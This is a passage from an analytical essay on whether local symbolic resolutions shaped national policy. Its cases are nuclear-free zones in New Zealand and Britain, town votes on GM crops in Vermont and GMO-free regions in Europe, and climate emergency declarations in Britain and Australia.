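French testing helps explain why New Zealanders cared so much about a danger that seemed remote. In 1963 more than 80,000 of them signed a petition to keep the southern hemisphere free of nuclear arms, and by the late 1960s milk in New Zealand and Samoa contained more radioactive strontium than normal. But France had been testing in Polynesia since 1966, both under New Zealand governments that welcomed American ships and under ones that didn't, so the tests cannot explain why the policy changed in 1984. In July 1985 French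 agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. The bombing hardened opinion and may have made the Act easier to pass, but the government had refused the *Buchanan* five months earlier.

The ship protests fit the timing better. After 1975 the Peace Squadron, a loose fleet of yachts and small boats, went out to meet each visiting nuclear ship. Robie reports that 40,000 people protested against one warship visit in a single week. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, 25,000 women marched in Auckland in May 1983, and opposition to visits by armed warships rose from 32 percent in 1978 to 72 percent in 1983. The declarations began partway through that rise. They may have contributed to it, but so did Ronald Reagan, whose talk of the "Evil Empire" frightened people in New Zealand as well as America.

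The declarations brought the issue to places no warship would visit, which harbour protests could not do. Queenstown, an inland mountain resort, declared itself nuclear-free in 1986. The campaign also gave politicians a way to take part. Nelson's MP, Philip Woollaston, spoke for the petition at the council, and the former Labour prime minister Wallace Rowling supported a similar motion covering the surrounding area. Both belonged to Labour, which was about to adopt the demand nationally, so it is hard to say whether the councils influenced the party or its members influenced the councils.

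Labour's internal politics are the best-documented explanation for the ban in its final form. Robie, writing the following year, credited the strength of the peace movement with stopping the *Buchanan*. Capie attributes the refusal to a handful of party officials and backbenchers over four days, and does not mention any council. The two accounts are compatible if those officials knew that most of the country was behind them, but they would have known that from polls and marches even without the zones.

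The public did not clearly choose the result, either. Polls showed that New Zealanders wanted both to ban nuclear ships and to stay in ANZUS. *Ideology and the ANZUS dispute*, a thesis on the quarrel, argues that the New Left had shaped both the peace movement and the Labour Party by 1984, and that public dislike of nuclear weapons allowed them to push through a break with Washington that voters had not asked for. The political scientist Amy Catalinac, whose article appears in Pearls and Irritations' *How and why New Zealand withdrew or was forced from ANZUS*, puts more weight on a wish for an independent foreign policy. Comparing New Zealand with Australia, which stayed in the alliance, she suggests that countries rediscover this wish when they stop feeling threatened. In a 1986 survey that fits her argument, 48 percent of New Zealanders named nuclear war as their greatest worry and only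 11 percent named an armed invasion. Protection against invasion therefore mattered less to them than the risk that an ally might draw them into a nuclear war.

### Britain's nuclear-free councils

Manchester's city council declared the city nuclear-free on 5 November 1980, four months before Devonport. In the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Responses from Manchester City Council*, the council describes the city as the first in the world to do so. The council was objecting to the government's nuclear weapons policy and to its civil defence plans, which it thought futile.

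Other councils soon followed. In March 1982 a defence minister gave Parliament a list of councils that had asked the government not to make or station nuclear weapons within their boundaries. The list included Liverpool, Hull, Derby and Durham county (Hansard, 1982). By then all eight Welsh county councils had declared themselves nuclear-free, and campaigners proclaimed the whole of Wales a zone. Yorkshire CND's *The loss of nuclear free local authorities* counts more than 150 nuclear-free councils by the end of 1982, covering over 60 percent of the population of England, Scotland and Wales. South Yorkshire put up road signs to tell visitors they were entering a nuclear-free zone.

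British councils, like Nelson's, could not keep out missiles, because American missiles would go to military bases, where councils had no planning powers. But the government's nuclear plans relied on councils for civil defence. In a war, councils were supposed to run emergency centres, feed and house survivors, and keep some kind of administration going. The government had few people of its own to do this.

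### Hard Rock

The British government planned a national civil defence exercise, Hard Rock, for September and October 1982. According to Subterranea Britannica's *Civil Defence in the 1980s*, it was to be the biggest since the 1960s and to involve all the county councils. An exercise two years earlier had produced alarming forecasts of destruction, so the planners assumed a smaller attack this time. CND said even this attack would kill 12.5 million people, and nicknamed the exercise "Hard Luck".

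According to Statewatch's *Civil Defence* (1991), a report to a Greater London Council committee in November 1981 recommended that the council do nothing to plan or run the exercise. Ministers still seemed relaxed the following February, when one told Parliament that no county had said it would stop planning for war because it was nuclear-free. He added that the counties knew their duty under 1974 regulations, quoted in Hansard, to plan "against the effects of a hostile attack". Councils could apparently meet that duty with written plans and still stay out of an exercise.

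By July 1982, twenty authorities, all run by Labour, had refused to take part. Subterranea Britannica gives a higher figure, about half the councils. England and Wales had just over fifty county-level authorities, so twenty would be somewhat less than half, and others may have planned to take part only partially. In mid-July the home secretary, William Whitelaw, postponed the exercise indefinitely. Statewatch's *"Hard Rock" civil defence exercise cancelled* (1991), an archive entry based on that week's newspapers, says the boycott forced him to.

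The collapse of Hard Rock is a stronger case of local influence than anything in the freeze campaign. The government's plan collapsed within weeks of the councils refusing to help, and no other explanation carries much weight. The nuclear-free declarations were only one reason for the refusals. Money was another, and so was party politics, since Labour had won many county councils in 1981 and its councillors were happy to embarrass a Conservative government. The declarations had put councils on record against nuclear war planning, so taking part would have looked hypocritical, but the exercise was stopped by the councils' refusal to supply staff and buildings.

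The government closed the gap in 1983 with regulations that required councils to make and update civil defence plans, train staff and take part in exercises. It overrode local choice, much as Congress later did with Vermont's law on food labels. According to the Wellcome Collection's *Civil Defence Working Group*, a number of councils declared themselves nuclear-free in response to the regulations.

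The nuclear-free councils at first resisted the regulations, then did as little as they could under government pressure. Before writing a plan, they drew up "planning assumptions" about what a nuclear attack would do to their area. This used up time and produced a more realistic picture of the destruction than the government wanted to publicise. In 1984 the Greater London Council set up a unit to develop nuclear-free policies. Parliament abolished that council and the six metropolitan counties, including South Yorkshire, in 1986. Quarrels over spending had much more to do with the abolition than nuclear weapons did, but it showed how vulnerable British councils were when they annoyed the national government.

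The NFZ Bulletin, a newsletter for the British zones, later listed the movement's victories as the cancellation of Hard Rock, delay in carrying out the regulations, a government retreat over burying nuclear waste, and the discovery of the routes used to transport weapons and waste. The newsletter had an interest in presenting the movement as successful, and people living near proposed waste sites would have objected without nuclear-free zones. Even so, the list included no change in Britain's nuclear weapons. The first American cruise missiles reached the Greenham Common air base in November 1983, about a month after more than 300,000 people had protested in London. The government also kept its plan to replace its older submarine-launched missiles with Trident, an American system that entered British service in 1994.

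### Why the results differed

The peace researcher Owen Wilkes told Robie that New Zealand did not have a "brilliant Labour government which is dedicated to pacifism". Wilkes thought the government had simply responded to public opinion, while governments elsewhere had ignored similar majorities. His explanation underrates how much the elections mattered and how much more Britain's campaigners were asking for.

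| | New Zealand | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population in declared zones | 61 percent in 1984 | Over 60 percent at the end of 1982 |
| Main demand | Keep out visiting nuclear ships | Give up Britain's own weapons and refuse American ones |
| Next election | Labour won in 1984 with 43 percent | Conservatives won in 1983 with 42 percent |
| Breakaway party | Split the right | Split the left |
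| Policy afterwards | Legal ban in 1987 | Cruise missiles in 1983, then Trident |

In both countries the Labour Party took up the demand. British Labour fought the 1983 election on a promise to cancel Trident, refuse cruise missiles and adopt a non-nuclear defence. It won only 28 percent of the vote, while an alliance that included former Labour politicians took 25 percent. The Conservatives won with almost exactly the share that brought New Zealand's Labour Party to power a year later. If the breakaway parties had appeared on the opposite sides, people might now credit the British councils with leading the way to a national policy and regard Ross's campaign as a minor episode.

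Luck explains only part of the difference. New Zealand had no nuclear weapons to give up and was far from any enemy. The loss of American military cooperation became clear only after the government had committed itself to the ban. British voters were being asked to disarm with Soviet forces a few hundred miles away. Many disliked the cruise missiles, but polls generally found a majority against giving up Britain's nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own. A council that represented its residents' views in opposing a missile base may therefore not have represented them in opposing Trident.

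In New Zealand, the declarations supported a demand that a party had already put into practice once, and that party then won the election. In Britain, the party with the same position lost, and afterwards councils had influence only where ministers needed their staff and buildings. Councils could stop a civil defence exercise but had no control over missiles on a military base, and their influence shrank once ministers rewrote the rules. So the number of declarations and how much of the country they covered did not determine whether they became national policy.

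### The two policies in 2026

New Zealand's ban has outlasted the party dispute that produced it. National opposed the law until a few weeks before the 1990 election, when it changed its position as the polls tightened. Asked why, a senior figure close to the party's leader said "Chernobyl". During the 2005 campaign, it emerged that National's leader, Don Brash, had told visiting American politicians that the policy would be "gone by lunchtime" if he won. Labour used the remark against him, National lost narrowly, and his successor promised to keep the law unchanged.

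The policy has come under pressure again this year but shows little sign of changing. In June 2026 Prime Minister Christopher Luxon, of the National Party, said it would not change (Waenga, *Ka Tohe Ngā Kākāriki*, 2026). In July the new American ambassador, Jared Novelly, said he would love to see nuclear ships in New Zealand waters but had found no appetite for changing the law (Otago Daily Times, *US ambassador targets nuclear-free policy*, 2026). In September the foreign minister, Winston Peters, complained that New Zealanders mythologise the policy and forget its costs (Oliver, *Not without costs*, 2026). The final election count in November left Luxon's coalition without a majority and dependent on the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in office (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). A government that weak has little reason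 to reopen an issue that hurt National in 2005.

In practice the ban now restricts less than it did. The United States decided in 1991 to take nuclear weapons off its surface ships, so the law now mainly keeps out nuclear-powered ships. An American warship visited in 2016 for the first time in more than thirty years, and the two countries' forces work together closely again. Capie doubts that the law has reduced nuclear dangers anywhere else, and notes that three more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1987. Of the four levels at which a resolution might matter, New Zealand's campaign reached adopted policy but had little visible effect on outcomes in the world.

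Britain still keeps a submarine armed with Trident missiles on patrol and is building four new ones to replace the current fleet. In June 2025 the Labour government, whose party had given up its policy of unilateral disarmament in 1989, announced that it would also buy American F-35A jets, which can carry nuclear bombs. That November, Nuclear Free Local Authorities, the network that the nuclear-free councils formed in 1982, marked the forty-fifth anniversary of Manchester's declaration with a briefing on the network's early history, according to Salisbury CND's *Nuclear Free Local Authorities* (2025).

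## Votes against genetically modified crops in Vermont and Europe

Vermont's town meetings brought the nuclear freeze into the national news in 1982. Twenty years later, they took up genetically modified (GM) crops, which are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for example by adding a bacterial gene that protects maize from insects. In Europe, regional governments declared themselves free of GM organisms (GMOs). Binding laws eventually followed in both Vermont and Europe.

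The main scientific bodies have found approved GM crops no riskier than conventional ones. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded this in 2016, and the European Food Safety Authority found no scientific justification for several national bans, according to World Grain, a trade publication. But opponents also had complaints that food safety tests could not settle. *A Grassroots Battle over Biotech Farming* (Mullins, 2004) describes a study in which pollen from a GM grass drifted as far as 13 miles from test fields in Oregon. An organic farmer whose crop picks up altered genes may be unable to sell it as GM-free, and may face a patent claim from the company that owns them. Opponents also feared that a few seed companies would control farming, and they wanted labels so that shoppers could choose.

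### Vermont's town resolutions

The first Vermont towns voted in 2000, and three activist groups began a statewide campaign in October 2001. Ben Grosscup, a student who worked on it, wrote in *Why Organize A Town Meeting Campaign On Genetic Engineering?* (2002) that organisers had little hope of reforming a federal government they thought the industry had bought. The groups supplied sample wording, and residents petitioned to put it before their town meetings. Most of the resolutions asked state legislators and Vermont's members of Congress for labels on GM foods and seeds, and for a moratorium on growing GM crops.

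In March 2002, 28 of the 31 Vermont towns that took up a resolution against genetically modified crops passed one, according to the Institute for Social Ecology's *Vermont Towns Vote Against Biotech Foods* (2002). Another 36 towns followed in 2003, while three voted no and four tabled the question, according to CropChoice's *36 More Vermont Towns Against Genetic Engineering* (2003). Rochester, the only town to vote the resolution down in 2002, passed one the next year. Mullins puts the total at 79 by March 2004, and Grosscup counted 85 in Gene Watch's *Mass Movement* (2007). Most of these figures come from campaigners, but they are consistent with one another. About a third of Vermont's towns backed the campaign over seven years, roughly half as many as had backed the freeze in a single day.

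Many of the texts stated that GM foods had been shown to damage the environment and could seriously harm people's health. The health claim went well beyond the evidence, and voters who only wanted labels had to accept it along with the rest of the text.

The Vermont Farm Bureau and the Vermont Grocers' Association wrote to every town's select board, its elected executive, to discourage debate. Eight towns tried to go further in 2002 by declaring a local moratorium or discouraging planting. The secretary of state, Deborah Markowitz, held that they had no such power. Grosscup's *Movement Against Genetic Engineering Passes a Milestone* (2002) explains that Vermont towns can regulate only what the state has specifically authorised, so they could only state an opinion on GM crops.

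The industry fought a binding measure in California much harder than the Vermont resolutions, which restricted nobody and which it had answered with a mailing. On the day of Vermont's 2004 town meetings, voters in Mendocino County approved a ban on growing GM crops. Mullins reports that industry spent an estimated $620,000 against the ban and lost to a campaign that spent about $100,000. The ban had little effect on local farmers, since none of them grew such crops. Els Cooperrider, who organised it, warned that the industry would not be caught by surprise again. Four California counties voted on similar bans that November, and only Marin passed one. Over the next few years, more than a dozen state legislatures barred local governments from regulating seeds.

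### From the towns to a state law

Vermont's legislature took up parts of the towns' demands one at a time. In 2004 it required clearer labels on GM seed, the first such law in the country, but the moratorium never passed.

In 2003, many towns had added a third demand, that seed companies pay for contamination. The state Senate passed a bill requiring this 26–1 in 2005, according to Rural Vermont's *Vermont Senate Passes Farmer Protection Act*. The House rejected that version in January 2006, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, or BIO (2006), praised the vote as a defeat for "anti-farming interests". The House then voted 77–63 and the Senate 19–8 for a compromise that would have let farmers sue manufacturers over contamination that cost them more than $3,500. Governor Jim Douglas vetoed it that May, calling it unnecessary and divisive and predicting that companies would raise prices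 or restrict seed sales, according to an Associated Press report reposted in GMWatch's *Governor vetoes GE seed liability bill* (2006). The House majority was far too small to override the veto.

In May 2014, Vermont became the first state to require labels on GM food without waiting for other states to act. Act 120 made companies state on the package that the food was genetically modified and barred them from calling it "natural" (Murphy 2015, in *Act 120 A History*).

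The resolutions probably helped, mostly by building activists' capacity to campaign. Rural Vermont, one of the three groups behind the 2002 campaign, was also in the coalition that lobbied for the labelling law. Farm Aid (2014), a charity that supports family farmers, reports that the coalition drew on activists from many years of earlier fights over GM. Bobby Starr, a Democratic state senator from a remote rural district, had tried to weaken the liability bill in 2005. By 2014 he supported labelling because constituents kept raising it, including at their annual town meetings, according to an *Atlantic* article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2014). His account mentions conversations with neighbours but not formal votes.

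Other changes between 2006 and 2014 matter at least as much. Douglas had left office, and his Democratic successor signed the law. David Zuckerman, a legislator who backed it, told The Organic & Non-GMO Report that farmers were less organised against labels because labels did not restrict what they could grow. About half the states were also expected to consider labelling bills in 2014, and Connecticut and Maine had already passed laws that would take effect only if enough neighbouring states did the same. Vermont would probably have debated a labelling law without the town votes, though it might have been slower to act alone.

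### How Congress replaced Vermont's law

The food industry immediately turned to the federal government. Its main lobby, the Grocery Manufacturers Association, threatened to sue Vermont and warned of a "50-state patchwork" of rules. Mike Pompeo, a Republican congressman from Kansas, had already introduced a bill to stop other states from following Vermont, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Vermont's GMO labeling law* (2014). In July 2015 the House passed a version of the bill by 275–150 (GMWatch). That version would have left labelling voluntary and overridden state laws.

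The bill stalled in the Senate in March 2016 on a 48–49 vote, according to WHYY's *Tiny Vermont brings food industry to its knees on GMO labels*. Vermont, a state of about 620,000 people, had a labeling law due to take effect on 1 July, with fines for companies that ignored it. General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide, because making separate packages for one state would cost too much. Consumer Reports found that Mars, Kellogg, ConAgra and Campbell Soup made similar decisions.

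Senators Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, announced a compromise GMO labeling bill on 23 June 2016. The Senate passed it 63–30 on 7 July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Senate Passes Bipartisan GMO Labeling Bill to Preempt Vermont Law* (2016), and the House then passed it 306–117. President Obama signed it on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's labeling law took effect.

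| | House bill, 2015 | Vermont's law | Federal law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies disclose GM ingredients? | No | Yes | Yes, except restaurants and very small manufacturers |
| In what form? | None required | Words on the package | Words, a symbol or a digital link, as the company chooses |
| Can states set different rules? | No | Not affected | No |

Under the U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016), a company that chose the digital link could print only "Scan here for more food information" next to it, and a shopper without a smartphone would have to telephone. The law also barred states from requiring labels on GM seed, which Vermont had done since 2004, so Congress overrode two of the state's laws. It left state legal remedies alone, and a liability law like the one Douglas vetoed would therefore probably still be allowed.

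Vermont's senators, Bernie Sanders and Patrick Leahy, objected to both the weaker labels and the preemption (Fortune 2016). But the outcome was a partial success as well as a backlash, because Roberts had wanted voluntary labels and the industry had opposed a national requirement. The farm news service Agri-Pulse, in a report reposted by GMWatch, judged that the approaching Vermont deadline and the companies' decision to comply had limited Roberts's bargaining power, although the deal still met most of the industry's priorities. Vermont was not the only reason for mandatory disclosure, since Stabenow had always insisted on some form of it, but without the deadline the two sides could have disagreed for years.

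Of the four levels of effect, the Vermont campaign reached adopted national policy, though in a weakened form. It did not reduce the planting of GM crops. GM varieties made up 45 percent of American corn in 2004 and now make up more than 90 percent. The towns had been asking Vermont's members of Congress for labels since 2002, but Congress required labels only when a binding state law was about to cost large companies money.

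The federal standard is now moving closer to what Vermont wanted. Eichenberger of the National Agricultural Law Center reports that a federal appeals court ruled in October 2025 that the Department of Agriculture had wrongly exempted highly refined foods, such as oils and sugars in which tests can no longer detect the altered DNA. In August 2026 a district court ordered this exemption and the rules allowing disclosure by link or text message to end on 1 January 2028. Begley and Schultz (2026), in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*, add that the department had asked to keep the link and text rules until 2029. Shoppers may therefore get on-package labels on more foods twelve years after Congress overrode Vermont, though this would result from a lawsuit won by retailers and campaigners rather than from town meeting votes.

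### Europe's GMO-free regions

European national governments acted against GM crops before their regions organised. Tiberghien and Papic (2006) recount in *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* that Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned a GM maize soon after the EU approved it in the winter of 1996–97. In June 1999 the EU's environment ministers stopped approving new GM products until stricter rules were in place. Approvals resumed only in 2004.

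The province of Upper Austria then tried to ban GM crops, arguing that its small farms and unusually high share of organic farmers made it a special case. In 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, rejected the ban for lack of scientific evidence. The province appealed, and the EU's courts finally dismissed the case in 2007. The province's agriculture minister, Josef Stockinger, had described the challenge as a David and Goliath exercise, "partly designed to raise the level of attention surrounding this debate", according to Times Higher Education's *Upper Austria to appeal against Commission rejection of GMO ban*.

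On 4 November 2003, Upper Austria, Tuscany and eight other regions declared themselves a network of GMO-free regions. Twenty regions signed a charter in Florence in February 2005. *Twenty EU regions defend right to ban biotech production* (2005), the US agriculture department's report on the meeting, describes a possible change of strategy, because the organisers now meant to work within EU law. The network had 36 members by December 2005, according to CIPRA's *Increasingly dense network of GMO-free regions* (2005). Members could refuse GM crops on public land or withhold subsidies, but joining the network did not override farmers' right under EU law to plant approved crops.

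In March 2015 the EU changed that law with Directive 2015/412, which gave member states two ways to keep out a crop the EU approves. A state can ask the company applying for approval to leave out all or part of its territory, without giving reasons. If the company refuses, or has already received approval, the state can impose its own ban on grounds such as farming policy, land use or social and economic effects. Dobbs (2015), a law lecturer, describes the directive as a compromise that its drafters hoped would also speed up approvals and persuade states to lift their older bans.

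The NFU's *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs* lists 19 of the 28 member states as having opted out by the October 2015 deadline. Seventeen opted out for their whole territory, though Germany made an exception for research. Belgium opted out only for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom only for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

### Did the regions cause the opt-out?

The regions do not seem to have started the process, since the national bans and the 1999 moratorium came years before their network. They did not win over many governments either. Chicago Policy Review's *The Changing Landscape of GMO Policy in the EU* summarises a study by Jale Tosun and Susumu Shikano, who found that the network grew mainly by adding regions in countries that already had members. Its two founding regions were in Austria and Italy, which had banned GM maize years earlier. The Basque Country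 was also an early member, but Spain grew more GM maize than any other EU country and did not opt out.

Tiberghien and Papic give the regions more credit. They argue that after 2003 governments could not reach a qualified majority for or against GM approvals, which left the Commission to approve crops on its own and take the blame. They say this gave outsiders, including the regions, room to influence the agenda. In April 2006 the Commission held a conference in Vienna on growing GM and other crops side by side, with all 25 governments and more than 700 participants. However, Tiberghien and Papic wrote before the directive, so their evidence concerns attention and debate and cannot show who caused the change in law.

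The grounds in the directive are a better hint of the regions' influence. Upper Austria lost in 2003 because it could not show that GM crops were a special danger there. Twelve years later, states could rely on arguments about farm structure and land use much like Upper Austria's. The regions may have helped make those arguments respectable. But Austria's national government had the same interest and a vote in the Council, where the member states decide, so it could have made the arguments without the network.

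The network's clearest effect was probably in Britain. Wales and the Scottish Highlands had signed the Florence charter, and in 2015 Wales and Scotland opted out while England, whose government favoured the crops, did not. But the Welsh and Scottish governments could act because they already controlled farming policy.

The opt-outs changed little about what farmers grew. None of the five countries then growing GM maize opted out, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015), and the Irish government thought a formal ban pointless because nobody was going to plant the crops anyway. In practice, the directive mainly gave legal cover to national governments that had been defying the Commission for years.

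### New genomic techniques

The EU has since loosened its rules for crops made with new genomic techniques, especially the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which let breeders make small, precise changes without necessarily adding genes from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat many of these plants differently from older GM crops, and the Parliament approved the rules on 17 June 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reviews the result.

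The EU will treat NGT-1 plants, whose limited changes conventional breeding could also have produced, like conventional plants. More heavily modified plants, called NGT-2, stay under the GMO rules. At the Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide cannot qualify as NGT-1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Opponents of GM crops had campaigned against these traits most.

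The rules will apply from about the middle of 2028. Jessica Polfjärd, the member who steered them through the Parliament, called the vote a historic victory for farmers. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said it failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Because NGT-1 plants will no longer count as GMOs for most purposes, governments cannot use the 2015 opt-out to block them. A region that still calls itself GMO-free will be able to object to such a crop, but its national government will have much less power to act on the objection.

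## Climate emergency declarations

Climate emergency declarations spread much faster than Europe's GMO-free regions. Darebin, a council in Melbourne's northern suburbs, made the first on 5 December 2016, and only five more local governments had followed by June 2018. Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman (2021), in *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments’ Declarations of Climate Emergency*, counted 368 by June 2019 and 919 by that December. British local governments made 445 of the first 1,000.

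Later totals come from campaigners' lists, which count parish councils alongside national governments. Bailey (2021), in *Local Net Zero Emissions Plans*, took a total of 1,948 in 34 countries from one such list. By 2025 the same campaign counted more than 2,300 in 40 countries, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*. Most were in rich countries. When Bailey wrote, no African government, national or local, had declared an emergency.

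### What a declaration contains

A climate emergency declaration is a symbolic resolution. Like the freeze towns, a council that passes one often writes to its national government, but it usually also sets itself a goal. The most common goal is net zero, the point at which a place puts no more greenhouse gas into the air than it takes out.

London boroughs' declarations are very similar. Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021), in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, suspect that councils worked from a template or copied Lambeth, the first borough to declare. A typical text mentions the goal of holding global warming to 1.5°C, lists what the borough has already done, declares the emergency and asks the government for resources.

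Harvey-Scholes (2019), in *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation?*, examined 237 British declarations for a research group at the University of Exeter. Two-thirds set a deadline for cutting emissions to zero or close to it, most often 2030, and 89 percent ordered an action plan or a report. In 57 percent of cases the council had also written to the national government, mainly to ask for powers and money.

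Councils elsewhere seem to have aimed less at their national governments. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues read 300 declarations from 24 countries and found that 13 percent tried to get another level of government to act. Part of the gap probably arises because the two studies sorted the texts differently and the international one deliberately gave more weight to countries with few declarations.

### Who pushed for them

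Howarth and colleagues interviewed 16 academics, policymakers and campaigners about London, where 28 of the 32 boroughs declared a climate emergency between January 2019 and January 2020. The interviewees most often credited local activists with the declarations. One policymaker recalled packed public galleries at most of the meetings where a declaration passed. Activists often had friends in the local parties, especially Labour, who could put forward a motion.

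Councils also copied one another. A campaigner described "a bit of a copycat thing", in which a borough felt it had to declare because its neighbour had, and doubted that much thought went into the deadlines. Councils run by other parties could use a declaration to criticise the Conservative government. All 21 Labour and all three Liberal Democrat boroughs declared, but only four of the eight Conservative ones did.

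The four boroughs that refused had different reasons. A councillor in Barnet argued that Parliament had already declared an emergency for the whole country. Bromley's councillors said they preferred action to words, and without a declaration the borough set a net-zero date of 2029, a year earlier than most boroughs that declared an emergency.

The declarations themselves give a different impression of why councils acted. In the sample of 300, a third cited international agreements or scientific reports, 24 percent the council's own environmental record, 22 percent pressure from citizens and environmental groups, and 14 percent the example of other cities. Another 15 percent gave no reason. Councillors drafting a formal text are more likely to mention the Paris Agreement than protesters, so the interviews are probably the better guide to what happened. One of the clearest cases of position-taking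 on record is the German town of Villingen-Schwenningen, where officials recommended the declaration on the grounds that it "would not hurt".

### Did the councils move Parliament?

The strongest case for national influence comes from Britain. Bristol's council declared a climate emergency in November 2018. Within eight months, the House of Commons had declared one too, and the government had written a net zero target into law.

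| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | The energy minister says the government will seek advice on a tougher long-term climate target |
| 8 October 2018 | The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, publishes its report on 1.5°C of warming |
| 15 October 2018 | British, Scottish and Welsh ministers formally ask the Committee on Climate Change when to reach net zero |
| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion, a civil disobedience movement, launches in London |
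| 13 November 2018 | Bristol becomes the first British council to declare a climate emergency |
| January–April 2019 | Nine London boroughs declare |
| 15 February and 15 March 2019 | Pupils strike from school over climate change |
| 15–25 April 2019 | Extinction Rebellion blocks roads and bridges in central London |
| 23 April 2019 | The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg speaks to MPs at Westminster |
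| 28–29 April 2019 | Scotland's first minister and the Welsh Government declare an emergency |
| 30 April 2019 | The environment secretary, Michael Gove, meets Extinction Rebellion |
| 1 May 2019 | The House of Commons declares an emergency |
| 2 May 2019 | The Committee on Climate Change recommends net zero by 2050 |
| 12 June 2019 | The prime minister, Theresa May, announces that the government will legislate for it |
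| 27 June 2019 | The new target becomes law |

Ministers asked the Committee on Climate Change for advice on net zero four weeks before Bristol voted, so the councils did not put it on the government's agenda. The committee, now called the Climate Change Committee, is an independent body that Parliament set up under the Climate Change Act 2008. That Act already required the country to cut its emissions by 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050, and ministers asked whether the figure should be 100 percent and by what date. The committee would have answered whatever the councils did.

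The Commons declaration is a more plausible result of the council votes. Labour, then in opposition, put forward the motion, and Labour councils had been passing similar ones since January. The party's leaders could have got the idea from their own councillors, but they could equally have got it from protesters. By April, Extinction Rebellion's first demand was that the government declare a climate and ecological emergency, and it had just spent eleven days disrupting London, with more than 1,000 arrests. One of the academics in the London study recalled that people were already talking about 1.5 degrees before Extinction Rebellion and the school strikes, and that governments started to declare emergencies only after the huge spring demonstrations.

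In London, only nine of the 28 boroughs that eventually declared had done so before 1 May, and Labour ran all nine. To a Conservative minister, these votes were mainly evidence of what political opponents wanted. The four Conservative boroughs that declared all did so in July 2019 or later, after a Conservative prime minister had changed the law.

The government did not oppose Labour's motion, and MPs approved it without a vote. The motion called for net zero before 2050 but did not require ministers to act, so it was in effect another symbolic resolution.

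The law, by contrast, met some resistance inside the government. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, warned May in a letter that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion. Public pressure may have mattered. In the European Parliament elections of 23 May, the Greens won about 12 percent of the British vote and the Conservatives about 9, though Brexit explains most of the Conservative collapse. May had also announced her resignation, and a climate law was one of the few large things she could still do. Parliament could make the change quickly, through an order that replaced a single percentage in the 2008 Act, and MPs approved it without a vote.

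The councils had no visible influence on the content of the law. Most of them wanted net zero by 2030, and Extinction Rebellion wanted it by 2025, but the government adopted the committee's date of 2050.

The councils probably helped a little to make the word "emergency" respectable before Labour brought it to the Commons, and to show MPs that concern extended beyond the protesters in London. If no council had voted, Parliament might have chosen a different word that May. The net-zero law would very likely have passed anyway, because ministers had asked for the committee's advice and received it, and the marches and elections were adding pressure for the law.

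The influence of national declarations on local ones is easier to see than the reverse. Nineteen London boroughs declared a climate emergency after Parliament had, and the worldwide total of declarations more than doubled in the second half of 2019. The national declaration required little of the government, but it made it easier for hundreds of councils to follow.

### Targets without powers

Harvey-Scholes looked at emissions figures for 114 British authorities and found that a council's own buildings, vehicles and energy use generally account for less than 5 percent of emissions in its area. Even a council that reached net zero in its own operations would depend on residents, businesses and the national government to cut the rest.

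Bailey explains that British councils have little room to act. Their local plans, which govern what people can build, must follow national policy and win approval from a central ministry. If a council rejects a polluting development, the developer can appeal to a national inspectorate. One policymaker in the London study recalled "scratching my head because the city authority just doesn't have the levers" when cities promised net zero. Campaigners noticed the same gap, and one pointed out that nearly all the declarations end by asking the government for more powers and funding.

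Councils have more control over preparing for the effects of climate change, such as flooding, which would protect their own residents directly. Yet only three of London's 28 declarations mention such preparation. Councillors promised the emissions cuts that the activists packing the galleries wanted.

Of 39 councils studied in the Australian state of Victoria that declared an emergency between 2016 and 2022, 34 went on to write dedicated climate action plans, according to the campaign site's summary of the research. Most of the plans focused on cutting emissions and preparing for a hotter climate, and gave less space to fairness, wildlife and Indigenous knowledge. An earlier RMIT University study of 30 Victorian councils also linked declarations to a stronger response, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Australia*.

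The link may not be causal. Of the 39 Victorian councils, 38 already belonged to regional alliances for working together on climate change. According to the study's abstract, reprinted by Aidt in *Beyond the words*, these alliances were important in pushing councils to be more ambitious. A council in an alliance would probably have written a climate plan eventually without declaring an emergency. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues similarly judged that most cities in their international sample had not adopted plans that went much further than what they already intended.

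British results have been uneven. IEMA's review of the declarations, *Local authorities and climate action*, found that nearly all the councils wanted to act but went about it in very different ways. Seven years after the main wave, 28 percent of local plans still lacked a strategic policy on climate change (Lepone (2026), in *Concerns raised about councils’ strategic climate policies*). Another investigation that November found that councils' commitments varied so widely that it described a "postcode lottery" for residents (Lepone (2026), in *Research reveals gaps in council climate action*).

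*Crisis as catalyst?*, a more sympathetic paper, proposes judging declarations by their diffuse effects on how city governments work, rather than by whether they produced a particular policy. This approach has some merit, since a declaration may help a climate officer win an argument with the highways department. But such effects are hard to separate from the influence of the people who wanted the declaration.

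None of these studies compares emissions in places that declared an emergency with emissions in similar places that did not. The comparison would be difficult even with good data, because most councils declared in 2019 and the pandemic disrupted emissions everywhere the following year.

### The American mayors

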